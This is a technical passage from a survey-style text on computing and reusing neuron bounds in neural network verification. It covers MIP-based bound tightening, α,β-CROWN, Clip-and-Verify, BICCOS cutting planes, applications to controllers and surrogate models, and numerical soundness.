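The partial models achieved these gains on 20 CPU threads, while α,β-CROWN used a GPU with more than 4,096 parallel threads. They need less computation because they use few binary variables. In the third-layer test above, using 21 of the 116 binary variables closed almost three quarters of the gap between the linear program and the full model, in less than 2% of the full model's time.

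Tighter bounds in one layer also tightened the bounds in the next. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, Liao and colleagues bounded the second layer with either linear programs or partial models, then used each set of bounds to compute intervals for the third. The intervals were clearly wider when they started from the linear programming bounds. This is why they solve many small problems, one for each neuron, instead of a few large ones for the outputs.

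α,β-CROWN, the leading competition verifier, uses coefficients that take less computation. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it still solves a MIP for smaller networks, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN. This suits the competition if, as Liao and colleagues say, most of its problems take only tens of seconds. Fast bounds were also the better choice for such problems in Zhao and colleagues' results.

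GPUs may also be able to compute tighter bounds than α-CROWN's. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds terms for pairs of neurons to the backward pass of linear bound propagation. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives values from only a small window of the previous layer, so two inputs can interact only if they share a window. The method computes terms only for these pairs on the GPU, without solving the large semidefinite programs that earlier methods of this type required.

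## Bounds used many times: controllers and surrogate models

In the image experiments, each image had its own set of allowed inputs, so a verifier could reuse the bounds only to check the nine wrong labels for that image. In other applications, many problems share one input region. An engineer may ask dozens of questions about the same controller over the same range of states, or run the same planning model every day with new prices. One set of bounds then serves all the problems, which can justify using much more computation to find it.

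Bounds remain valid when only the objective changes, because they depend on which inputs the problem allows. They remain valid when a new problem adds constraints, although recomputing them could make them tighter. They may become invalid if the new problem allows inputs that the old one excluded.

### The break-even point

Suppose a cheap method takes T₁ seconds to compute the bounds and the solver then needs s₁ seconds per problem. An expensive method takes T₂ seconds, after which the solver needs s₂ seconds. For n problems, the total times are T₁ + n·s₁ and T₂ + n·s₂, so the expensive method is faster overall when

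n > (T₂ − T₁) / (s₁ − s₂).

The numerator is the extra time spent tightening the bounds, and the denominator is the time saved on each problem. If the tighter bounds save no solving time, that extra time is never recovered.

The formula needs the average solving time for each method. If the solver times out with the bounds that are faster to compute, s₁ is at least the time limit, so using the limit for s₁ gives an upper estimate of the break-even point.

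### Unrolling a controller over time

Sosnin and Tsay studied networks that imitate model predictive control, a method that chooses each action by optimising a forecast of the system over the next few steps. Solving this optimisation problem in real time can take too long, while a trained network produces an action almost immediately. But the network only approximates the original controller, so the original's guarantees of safety and stability no longer apply and these properties have to be proved again for the network.

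The test system had four state variables and two control inputs. Sosnin and Tsay trained 100 deep networks, with six hidden layers of ten neurons each, and 100 wide networks, with a single hidden layer of 60 neurons. They trained each network on 30,000 examples.

One of the two tasks was reachability analysis, which asks where the system can be after four time steps. If x is the current state and f(x) is the network's action, the next state is

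Ax + B·f(x),

where A and B are fixed matrices. Inserting this expression into itself for each further step produces one large network. It contains four copies of the controller, joined by the state updates, which are linear and act like extra layers without ReLUs. The wide controller, with one hidden layer, becomes a network with four, and the deep controller becomes a network with 24. Both have 240 ReLUs. The copies share their weights, but each needs its own binary variables because the state differs from step to step.

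The added depth especially hurts loose methods, because a good controller pulls the system towards a target and the true ranges shrink at every step. Sosnin and Tsay plotted the bounds for a four-layer controller over three steps, and only the MIP-OBBT bounds shrank. The others grew exponentially, though the tighter methods' bounds grew much more slowly than interval bounds.

### Four steps ahead

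For each controller, Sosnin and Tsay chose a random direction and computed how far the state could move in that direction after four steps. The answer gives one face of a polyhedron that contains all the reachable states. Finding each further face requires solving another problem with the same network, the same input region and therefore the same bounds. They limited the solver to an hour per problem.

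The table shows the results for the deep controllers. The relaxation gap is the relative difference between the optimum of the LP relaxation and the true optimum. The fourth row uses a partitioned formulation, which splits each neuron's inputs into groups to strengthen the linear programs.

| Bounds | Relaxation gap | Tightening | Solving | Solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
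| Layer-wise OBBT | 66,960% | 1.7 s | 809 s | 76 |
| LP-OBBT | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| LP-OBBT, four groups | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| MIP-OBBT | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

Compared with interval arithmetic, MIP-OBBT breaks even at

(1,126 − 0.03) / (996 − 5.7) ≈ 1.1 problems,

so it is faster overall from the second problem. It overtakes LP-OBBT at the third problem and the version with four groups at the fourth. For a single problem, four groups are the fastest choice in the table, at 357 seconds in total.

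These figures probably understate the value of tight bounds, because the solving times are averages over only the problems that all the methods solved, which leaves out the hardest ones. If the 76 problems solved with interval bounds took 996 seconds on average, and each of the other 24 is counted as 3,600 seconds, the average is about 1,620 seconds. MIP-OBBT would then save time overall from the first problem, unless its average solving time over all 100 problems exceeded 495 seconds.

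The MIP-OBBT bounds on the final state also form the smallest box around the reachable states, which may be enough to prove that the controller is safe. If it is not, bounding the sum and difference of every pair of state variables would require solving 24 more problems. At the average times in the table, this would take 6.6 hours with interval bounds, 2.8 hours with LP-OBBT and 21 minutes with MIP-OBBT, including tightening. Sosnin and Tsay solved the problem for only one direction per controller, so these totals assume that other directions take about as long.

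Layer-wise OBBT, which tightens the bounds over short windows, did little better than interval arithmetic. Its weakness seems to lie in the transitions between time steps, where its windows lose the link between the state and the controller's action. Over a single pass through the same type of network, its output bounds were about as wide as those of LP-OBBT (33.1 and 33.4), but over four steps its relaxation gap was 13 times as large.

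α-CROWN was also a poor choice here. It took 65 seconds, about seven times as long as LP-OBBT, and left a larger gap of 8,302%. Linear programs are quick to solve for a network with 240 ReLUs, while α-CROWN converges slowly on deep problems. For large image classifiers the order of cost is the reverse.

With the wide controllers, the solver finished all 100 problems whichever bounds it used, so the averages are easier to compare. MIP-OBBT took 431 seconds to compute the bounds and reduced the average solving time to 7.8 seconds per problem, from 62.6 with interval arithmetic and 43.6 with LP-OBBT. Counting both steps, it becomes faster than interval arithmetic at the eighth problem, LP-OBBT at the twelfth and the version with four groups at the nineteenth. The break-even point comes later because these problems are easier, so even perfect bounds could save at most about a minute on each.

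### Why worst-case error gained less

The second task was to find the largest difference between the network's action and the original controller's over all states in the input region. The model contains one copy of the network and the original controller. Sosnin and Tsay describe the controller by the optimality conditions of its forecasting problem, which need their own binary variables and big-M constants. Tighter neuron bounds do not improve this part of the model.

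For the deep networks, MIP-OBBT narrowed the average output range from 130 to 23, but the solving time fell only from 1,238 to 885 seconds, and the number of problems solved rose from 67 to 73. Sosnin and Tsay conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the encoding of the original controller. Depth also matters less in this task, because the network appears only once and loose bounds have fewer layers to grow through.

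Even this modest gain was worthwhile, since the exact bounds took only 5.5 seconds to compute and saved about 350 seconds per problem. Sosnin and Tsay recommend always using the tightest method for this task.

The results for the wide networks are too noisy to rank similar methods. α-CROWN and LP-OBBT gave the same average output width, but the average solving time was 2,729 seconds with α-CROWN and 1,795 seconds with LP-OBBT. These averages cover at most 19 problems, because only 19 were solved with interval arithmetic and only 19 with CROWN.

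### Surrogate models of increasing size

Grimstad and Andersson tested how much bound tightening is needed for surrogate models of different sizes. They trained networks to approximate quadratic functions with one to six inputs, then minimised one network's output while holding another's at a fixed value. They ran five problems for each number of inputs, with a limit of 600 seconds for tightening and solving combined. The MIP-OBBT column gives the results of their LR procedure, which ignores the output and was allowed one second per subproblem.

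| Inputs | Neurons per hidden layer | Interval arithmetic | LP-OBBT | MIP-OBBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 5 | 0.016 s | 0.028 s | 0.057 s |
| 2 | 20, 10 | 0.09 s | 0.13 s | 0.42 s |
| 3 | 40, 20 | 0.48 s | 0.60 s | 4.0 s |
| 4 | 50, 20 | 3.6 s | 2.1 s | 8.9 s |
| 5 | 50, 30, 30 | 204 s (4 solved) | 140 s (4 solved) | 109 s |
| 6 | 80, 40, 40 | 433 s (2 solved) | 301 s (3 solved) | 274 s |

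The solver finished all five problems except where the table shows otherwise. Interval arithmetic was fastest for up to three inputs, LP-OBBT for four, and MIP-OBBT for five and six. Grimstad and Andersson suggest that the solver's own tightening is good enough for the smallest networks, so more tightening only adds to the total time.

The times include computing the bounds for just one problem, so the slower bounding methods would compare better if the bounds were reused. How much better depends on how long each problem takes to solve. With four inputs, the tightest procedure, NO-R, took 84 seconds to compute bounds and reduced the solving time from 1.64 seconds with LP-OBBT to 0.53 seconds. NO-R would become faster overall than LP-OBBT only at the 76th problem.

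### Planning oil production

Grimstad and Andersson's largest test was a planning problem for an offshore field with eight wells and two risers, the pipelines that carry the flow up to the platform. The task is to choose a riser for each well so as to maximise total oil production. Ten networks, one for each well and riser, replace a flow simulator and account for 520 of the optimisation model's 536 binary variables.

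In the version with deep networks, the solver found no feasible plan within an hour with bounds from interval arithmetic, LP-OBBT or LR. With the exact bounds from NO-R, it found the optimal plan and proved it optimal in 5 seconds, but computing those bounds had taken 10,161 seconds. When each subproblem was limited to 60 seconds, tightening the bounds took 3,543 seconds and solving took 57, a total of one hour.

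If we count an hour for each run that timed out, the exact bounds save time overall by the third run at the latest. Compared with the time-limited version, they take 6,618 more seconds to compute and save 52 seconds per run, so they save time overall only from the 128th run. Nearly exact bounds provided most of the benefit.

In a version with shallow networks, computing the exact bounds took 613 seconds and the final solve took 20. With interval bounds, the solver ran for the full hour without closing the last 7.5% of the gap. The plan it had found was already optimal, so the tighter bounds were needed only to prove this. A company that wants a good plan might not need that proof, but verification always requires one.

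NO-R's bounds are so tight partly because it uses limits on the network's output, in this model the fixed pressure at the end of each riser. For the deep riser networks, its bounds were on average about a quarter as wide as those from LR, which does not use those limits. But using them also restricts when the bounds can be reused, because a plan with a different pressure at the platform may need inputs that the old bounds exclude. Grimstad and Andersson warn that bounds can be reused only if changes between runs do not invalidate them. Changing the objective, for example to give one well's oil a higher value, is safe. LR's bounds would also remain valid if the pressure changed, but they were too loose for the deep version to be solved.

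### A thousand networks and one linear program per bound

The broadest evidence on LP-OBBT comes from Plate and colleagues, who trained 1,080 networks in 2025 and minimised the output of each. The networks approximated three test functions with two inputs and had one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. The strength of the l1 penalty on their weights also varied, and two thirds of the networks used clipped ReLUs.

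LP-OBBT cut the average bound width to 0.54 of the interval baseline and the solving time to 0.57. It also raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Both ratios are geometric means, and the time ratio covers only problems solved with both sets of bounds.

To judge whether solving the linear programs saves time overall, we need the actual times as well as the ratio of 0.57. Saving 43% of a 200-second solve more than makes up for a few seconds of tightening, but saving 43% of a 0.1-second solve does not unless the bounds are reused many times. A second study by Plate and colleagues, from 2026, gives both the tightening time and the solve time. It includes surrogate networks for biomass gasification, a step in making aviation fuel. The table shows averages over five networks per row, all with 30 neurons per layer and trained with an l1 penalty.

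| Layers | Tightening by LP-OBBT | Solving without it | Solving with it | Pays off from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 s | 0.51 s | 0.37 s | 8th problem |
| 6 | 3.0 s | 3.35 s | 1.06 s | 2nd problem |
| 8 | 7.2 s | 19.19 s | 2.47 s | 1st problem |

As in Grimstad and Andersson's tests, it takes fewer problems to recover the time spent tightening bounds when the network is larger. Tightening took about seven times as long with eight layers as with four, but the time saved per problem grew more than a hundredfold.

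Training without the penalty made the problems much harder. For networks with six layers, LP-OBBT reduced the total time from 2,301 to 612 seconds. With eight layers, the solver finished none of the five problems within two hours, with or without the tighter bounds.

In the 2026 study, Plate and colleagues also put three surrogate networks into a larger model of aviation fuel production and solved it for 14 scenarios, which differ in their limits on emissions and other parameters. The scenarios were well suited to testing reuse, but for this part they relied on Gurobi's built-in tightening instead of supplying bounds computed in advance, so the results do not show how much time reuse would save.

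The break-even formula also applies to modifying the network itself. Lastrucci and colleagues point out that heavy pruning can make sense for a surrogate used in many optimisation runs, while light pruning or none may be better for a single run. In the 2026 study, training a smaller network to imitate the original took 765 seconds and reduced the average solving time from 147 to 21 seconds. LP-OBBT on the original network took 1.2 seconds and reduced the solving time to 49 seconds. The smaller network therefore takes less total time than LP-OBBT only from the 27th problem onward. It also computes a slightly different function, so a property proved for it may not hold for the original.

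### Rescaling the weights

Plate and colleagues' 2025 study proposes another way to shrink the big-M coefficients, which leaves the network's function unchanged. It relies on the fact that, for any positive number c,

ReLU(c·a) = c·ReLU(a).

We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. The neuron's output becomes c times as large, and the next layer undoes the change. With a factor for every hidden neuron, the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer becomes

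w·cᵢ/cⱼ.

Plate and colleagues choose the factors that minimise the sum of the absolute weights and biases. The quotients make this problem awkward to solve directly. Using the logarithms of the factors as variables turns each term of the sum into an exponential function and makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the best factors.

In the previous section, the interval bounds were much narrower, but solving time fell by only 6%. The share of stable neurons did not change.

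The reason is that rescaling does not tighten the relaxation. Suppose a neuron has pre-activation a, output h and bounds l and u. After rescaling, these become ca, ch, cl and cu. Interval arithmetic does give exactly the bounds cl and cu, because each incoming interval has grown by its own factor and the new weights divide that factor out again. The two upper constraints of the big-M encoding are then

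ch ≤ ca − cl(1 − z)  and  ch ≤ cuz.

Dividing both by c gives the original constraints, with the same z. The other two constraints, ch ≥ 0 and ch ≥ ca, also reduce to the originals. Each solution of either relaxation therefore corresponds to a solution of the other with the same binary variables and network output, so the LP bound is the same before branching and after any sequence of branching decisions.

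The same argument applies to LP-OBBT, which returns its old bounds multiplied by c when run on the rescaled network. In the rescaled version of the running example from the previous section, the upper bound for b is still 0.5. Since c is positive, each bound keeps its sign, so rescaling can't make an unstable neuron stable.

Plate and colleagues' own plots are consistent with this. In a network with ten hidden layers, rescaling shrank the bounds in the hidden layers but left the output bounds unchanged, both with interval arithmetic and with LP-OBBT. A tighter relaxation would normally have narrowed the output bounds too.

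Smaller coefficients may still help a solver in practice. Solvers make rounding errors and accept a binary variable that is only nearly 0 or 1. If z is 0.00001 when it should be 0, the constraint h ≤ uz allows an output of 10 when u is a million, but only 0.001 when u is 100. Rescaling can also change the order in which the solver explores cases. Such effects, or chance, could explain the 6% reduction in solving time.

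Rescaling followed by LP-OBBT gave widths of 0.16 and solving times of 0.47, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for LP-OBBT alone, but these figures come from different sets of networks. The combined figures cover only the 360 networks with ordinary ReLUs, while those for LP-OBBT alone also include the 720 with clipped ReLUs. Clipping already keeps the intervals from growing, and LP-OBBT tightened the bounds of those networks noticeably only in the first few layers. The difference between the samples probably also explains why the share of stable neurons rose by 7.2 percentage points with the combination and by 5.5 with LP-OBBT alone, since rescaling cannot change that share except through rounding. To measure what rescaling adds, Plate and colleagues would have to report LP-OBBT alone on the same 360 networks. They also note that a few networks with exceptionally large gains may account for much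 of the average speed-up. The solver finished 299 problems with the combination and 303 with the original interval bounds.

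## Tighten again during the search

The methods so far compute the neurons' bounds before the search begins. Each branch of the search allows fewer inputs than the original problem, so a neuron's true range in a branch may be narrower than its initial bounds. A verifier can therefore tighten the bounds again during the search.

### What a branch adds

When the search fixes a neuron as active or inactive, it adds the condition a ≥ 0 or a ≤ 0. The neuron then needs no relaxation in that branch. For a neuron in the first layer, the condition is also a linear constraint on the network's inputs, which can tighten the bounds of other neurons.

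In the version of the running example where both first-layer neurons have a bias of −1, the two neurons cannot both be active. In the branch where the first neuron is active, x1 + x2 is at least 1. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0. Therefore a2 = x1 − x2 − 1 is at most 0, and the second neuron is inactive.

Fixing a neuron does not always tighten the bounds on other neurons. In the original running example, without the biases, a2 still ranges from −2 to 2 whichever way the search fixes the first neuron.

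In deeper layers, the condition a ≥ 0 is not linear in the inputs. But linear bound propagation gives a linear function U(x) that is never below a, so every input in the branch must satisfy U(x) ≥ 0. This constraint is weaker than a ≥ 0 because inputs for which a is negative may also satisfy it.

Bounds computed before a split remain valid in both branches. However, a bound computed in one branch may be invalid in the other, so it cannot serve as a big-M coefficient for the whole problem.

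### How β-CROWN uses the split

Back-substitution on its own ignores the condition that a branch adds. Consider the lower bound of b in the original running example, in the branch where the first neuron is active. There h1 = a1, and the lower line for the second neuron is αa2, so

b ≥ (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 − 2.5.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is −4.5 for every slope α. Before the split, a slope of 0 gave −2.5, so the split has made the bound worse. The minimum is at x1 = x2 = −1, where a1 is −2, and this point is outside the branch.

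β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. Since a1 is at least 0 in this branch, subtracting βa1 can only lower b:

b ≥ b − βa1.

With α = 0 and β = 1, both inputs cancel and the bound is −2.5, which is exact. In the inactive branch, the method adds βa1 instead of subtracting it. INVPROP handles output constraints the same way.

β-CROWN optimises the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps, and every nonnegative β gives a valid bound. The multipliers are variables in the dual of the branch's linear program. With the best multipliers and slopes, β-CROWN therefore gives the same bound as that linear program, provided that both use the same l and u for the earlier neurons.

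### Keep the bounds or recompute them

β-CROWN can tighten every neuron's bounds in every branch, but *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) explains that existing implementations compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, for example with α-CROWN, and then optimise only the output bound. Hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their bounds takes more time than the tighter relaxation saves.

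They give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Propagating the bounds again can take 10 seconds per branch. At that rate, handling 1,000 branches one after another would take almost three hours for the bounds alone.

Reusing the initial bounds makes each branch fast, but unsplit neurons keep the large triangles of the original problem, so the search may have to split many more neurons.

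### Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify updates the hidden neurons' bounds without a new backward pass. In a search that splits ReLUs, it works as follows:

1. Before the search, run linear bound propagation and store the linear lower and upper bounds of each unstable neuron as functions of the inputs.
2. In each new branch, turn the split conditions into linear constraints on the inputs.
3. Shrink the input box to fit these constraints, and evaluate the stored functions over the smaller box. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call this relaxed clipping.
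4. For selected neurons, optimise the stored functions under the constraints directly. This is complete clipping.
5. Bound the output with the new intermediate bounds. Discard the branch if this proves the property or if the constraints contradict each other.

Relaxed clipping has a simple formula. Suppose the constraint is g1·x1 + … + gn·xn + c ≤ 0. To find how large xi can be when gi is positive, set every other term to its smallest value over the box and solve for xi:

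xi ≤ −(c + Σ min(gj·xj)) / gi, where the sum covers all j other than i.

If gi is negative, the same expression gives a lower bound. In the biased example, the constraint is 1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so the formula gives x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0. The box shrinks to a quarter of its area, and a2 becomes provably inactive. For the large network above, updating the bounds this way takes 0.3 seconds per branch instead of 10.

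The smaller box still contains points that violate the constraint, such as x1 = x2 = 0. Suppose the first layer has a third neuron with a3 = 2·x1 + x2 − 0.5, which ranges from −3.5 to 2.5 over the original box. Over the clipped box it ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, so it still looks unstable. But when x1 + x2 is at least 1, a3 is at least 0.5.

Complete clipping finds this bound with one multiplier β:

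a3 ≥ a3 + β(1 − x1 − x2) = (2 − β)x1 + (1 − β)x2 − 0.5 + β.

Over the original box, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

−|2 − β| − |1 − β| − 0.5 + β.

This bound is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints at β = 1 and β = 2, where a coefficient changes sign. It equals −3.5 at β = 0, −0.5 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 2. The best bound is therefore 0.5, which proves the neuron active. In general, a program sorts the breakpoints and finds the one where the slope changes from positive to negative, which takes about n log n steps for n inputs. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time. The resulting bound is always valid but may not be the best possible.

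This procedure runs in parallel on a GPU. On a hard problem from the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi stopped after ten iterations. The average errors in the bounds were nearly the same.

For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input box instead of the ReLUs. Clip-and-Verify then takes its constraints from the output. In the running example, linear bound propagation with interval bounds for b gave

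0.6 − ReLU(b) ≥ −0.15 − 0.375·x1.

The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.525, so it does not prove the property for the whole box. But it is positive wherever x1 is below −0.4, so the property holds there, and the verifier can cut off this 30% of the box before it continues. Earlier verifiers used only the minimum.

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) avoids some of the loss from boxes by rotating them. The method changes the input coordinates so that one side of the new box is parallel to the split, then recomputes the bounds in each branch and keeps the tightest found so far. The paper's example network computes the larger of x and y as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Repeatedly halving x never quite lowers the upper bound to 1, but a single split along the line x = y does. On ACAS Xu, the paper's tool needed up to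 two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal, which halves one input at a time. Each split also involves solving small linear programs over the inputs, so running time falls by a smaller factor than the number of splits.

### How much clipping saves

The 96% reduction comes from lsnc, a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers. The table shows the total number of subproblems and total time on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box. In the relaxed version, the verifier clips each half after the split instead of clipping the whole box beforehand.

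| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (lsnc) | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, exploring 96% fewer subproblems cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, complete clipping explored the fewest subproblems but was the slowest of the three methods.

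The ACAS Xu totals depend heavily on one problem, which produced 5.5 million of the 7.2 million subproblems without clipping and 112,000 with complete clipping. Another problem timed out without clipping and took seven seconds with it. On the easier problems, the average number of subproblems fell from 12,615 to 6,350, but the average time rose slightly, from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues also added clipping to β-CROWN on 12 sets of image-classification problems in which the search splits neurons. Clipping reduced the average number of subproblems by 12% to 92%, with a median reduction of about 66%. The share of problems proved rose by a median of two percentage points and a maximum of 6.7. These results are more typical than the 96% figure.

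The gain was largest on the hardest problems. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN could not prove within three days that a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor model was stable. The proof took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the region of states was larger, the proof finished only with complete clipping.

Applying complete clipping to every neuron is often too slow, so it can be limited to the neurons with the highest scores. The score estimates how much a neuron's relaxation error affects the output, and choosing neurons by score gave faster searches than choosing them at random. On one set of colour photographs, the search without clipping verified 84 images and took 4.2 seconds per image. Clipping the 20 highest-scoring neurons per layer raised this to 86 images in about the same time. Clipping every neuron reduced the number of subproblems further,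 by more than half, but doubled the time and verified 85 images.

Relaxed clipping becomes weaker as the number of inputs grows, because it can tighten one pixel's range only if some values in that range violate the constraint whatever values the other pixels take. This is also why intervals tighten so little when propagated backwards. Complete clipping does not have this weakness, but its memory use grows with the number of subproblems, neurons and constraints.

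### Learning from finished branches

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, a method that carries information from one branch to others, whereas clipping uses the constraints within a branch. BICCOS turns each finished branch into a cutting plane, an extra inequality that tightens the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample.

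Suppose the verifier proves the property in a branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active:

z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

In general, if a finished branch fixes the neurons in a set P as active and those in a set N as inactive, the cut is

Σ z over P − Σ z over N ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Venus adds inequalities of the same form, but only for combinations of states that no input can produce. A combination that BICCOS excludes may well occur, as long as it contains no counterexample. The cut therefore holds only for the property that the verifier is checking.

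The running example shows both the use and the main weakness of such cuts. Suppose the property is that b is always negative. In the branch where the first neuron is inactive, linear bound propagation gives b ≤ −0.5, which proves the property there. The resulting cut is z1 ≥ 1, which means the first neuron must be active in any counterexample. But the search has already fixed that neuron as active in the only remaining branch, so the cut adds nothing. It would help in a different search that began by splitting the second neuron, because the cut would then fix the first neuron as active in both branches without another split.

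To strengthen a cut, BICCOS removes the splits that contributed least to the bound and checks whether the remaining ones still prove the property. If they do, the resulting cut involves fewer neurons and excludes more cases. BICCOS also starts with several short searches that split neurons in different orders and share their cuts, then continues with only one of these searches. Each cut enters bound propagation through a multiplier, as splits do in β-CROWN.

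BICCOS verified more images than β-CROWN on each of seven digit and colour-photograph classifiers, with the largest gain from 47.5% to 54.5%. The benefit of the multiple searches is less clear. When Zhou, Brix and colleagues added them to the basic version of BICCOS on ten benchmarks, the share verified rose on two, fell on four and stayed the same on the other four. The multiple searches also add about 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems.

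A verifier can use clipping and cuts together. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues compared the combinations on the same hardware. The last column gives the maximum number of problems that any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS with clipping | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
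| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping helped more than cuts on the two benchmarks with large networks, but cuts helped more on oval22. Much of the gain on oval22 came from MIP solvers, whose cuts BICCOS adds to its own when a network is small enough. Without the solvers' cuts, BICCOS proved 73% of the oval22 problems in Zhou, Brix and colleagues' tests, compared with 87% for the full version.

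### MIP solvers inside a GPU verifier

α,β-CROWN contains β-CROWN, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify, and it also uses MIP solvers on small networks. In one mode, called GCP-CROWN, a MIP solver runs alongside the GPU search and supplies general-purpose cutting planes. This tightens the relaxation but does not recompute the neurons' bounds.

Refined β-CROWN, which Liao and colleagues tested, uses MIPs to tighten the early neurons' bounds before the GPU search begins. It becomes too slow beyond about 2,000 ReLUs, so it seems to be an option for small, hard networks rather than a standard step.

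On large networks, a MIP solver may not even begin to branch. Zhou, Brix and colleagues tried CPLEX, a commercial solver, on image classifiers with 5.4 million to more than 30 million parameters. It could not solve the first LP relaxation within 200 seconds.

On small networks the comparison is closer. With the same 200-second time limit, the MIP-based verifier Venus2 proved 47.5% of the images for one colour-photograph classifier and β-CROWN proved 45.5%. Venus2 took five times as long on average, however. For a digit classifier, Venus2 proved 35.5% and β-CROWN proved 71%. BICCOS did better than both on each network.

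The cuts from BICCOS also help MIP solvers. In another test, Zhou, Brix and colleagues gave them to the kind of solver that Venus2 uses, without GPU bound propagation in the final solve. This setup was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks, so the advantage did not come only from the GPU.

### The competition and the remaining mnist_fc problems

α,β-CROWN has dominated VNN-COMP. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports its team's fourth win in a row in 2024, and it won again in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a field of eight teams, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets. The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026),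 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers again ran all the tools themselves on standard cloud hardware.

The wins through 2025 show that GPU branch and bound is the strongest general approach under the competition's rules. They are not a direct comparison with a MIP solver that has tightened bounds, because α,β-CROWN uses MIP solvers on some small networks. The 2025 rules also required machines of equal cost, and time limits are usually short. Both conditions disadvantage a method that needs 512 CPU threads to tighten its bounds, as the rolling horizon did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

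The best evidence on the other side is that Zhao and colleagues solved three difficult mnist_fc problems, including instance 48. It is unclear whether another verifier has solved instance 48 since. Neither *Clip-and-Verify* nor the BICCOS paper reports results on mnist_fc, although the benchmark's networks, with at most 1,536 ReLUs, are small enough for refined β-CROWN.

Complete clipping can also be combined with the rolling horizon. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe the two as independent, since clipping tightens bounds during the search with constraints that the verifier already has. Rolling-horizon bounds are valid in every branch, so a GPU search could start from them and tighten them further by clipping.

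## Check that the bounds are valid

An invalid bound can produce a false proof, which is more serious than the extra time a loose bound adds. The mistake is easy to miss because bounds that are slightly too tight look like an improvement, with narrower intervals, more neurons that appear stable, and a solver that finishes sooner.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that this makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

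Rounding errors in neuron bounds are usually tiny, but they matter when a bound is close to 0. If a neuron's true maximum is 0.0001 and rounding lowers the computed upper bound to −0.0001, the verifier treats the neuron as always inactive, and the model no longer describes the inputs that activate it.

The deployed network also rounds its calculations. The methods in the previous sections treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, but the program that runs may use lower precision or add the terms in a different order. A property proved for the exact function can therefore be false for the program.

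*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) and *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) showed that numerical error can lead even complete verifiers to declare a network robust when it is not.

### Solver tolerances

A MIP solver accepts a binary variable that is slightly off a whole number, typically by up to 0.00001. A neuron that should be off can then output up to 10 if its upper bound u is 1,000,000, but only 0.0001 if u is 10. Tighter bounds therefore make the solver's answers more reliable as well as faster to compute.

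This tolerance adds solutions to the model without removing any, so by itself it leads to loose bounds and false counterexamples. Running the network on a counterexample reveals whether it is false, but if it is, the verifier must keep searching that case or it may miss a real one.

The optimality tolerance is more dangerous for bounds. A linear programming solver stops when no variable seems able to improve the objective by more than a small amount, such as 0.000001, per unit of change. With that tolerance, the reported maximum may be too low by 1 if a variable could still move by 1,000,000, but the error from a variable that could move by only 10 is at most 0.00001.

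MIP solvers also stop once the best solution found is close enough to the dual bound. The true maximum may lie between the two, so u has to come from the dual bound, as it does when the solver stops at a time limit.

### Bounds from a different problem

A bound can also become invalid without any numerical error. In the running example, suppose we widen the range of x1 from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.6] but keep the old upper bound of −0.5 for b. The neuron is still encoded as off, so we would wrongly conclude that 0.6 − ReLU(b) is always positive. At x1 = 1.6 and x2 = 0, h1 and h2 are both 1.6, so b is 0.7 and the output is −0.1.

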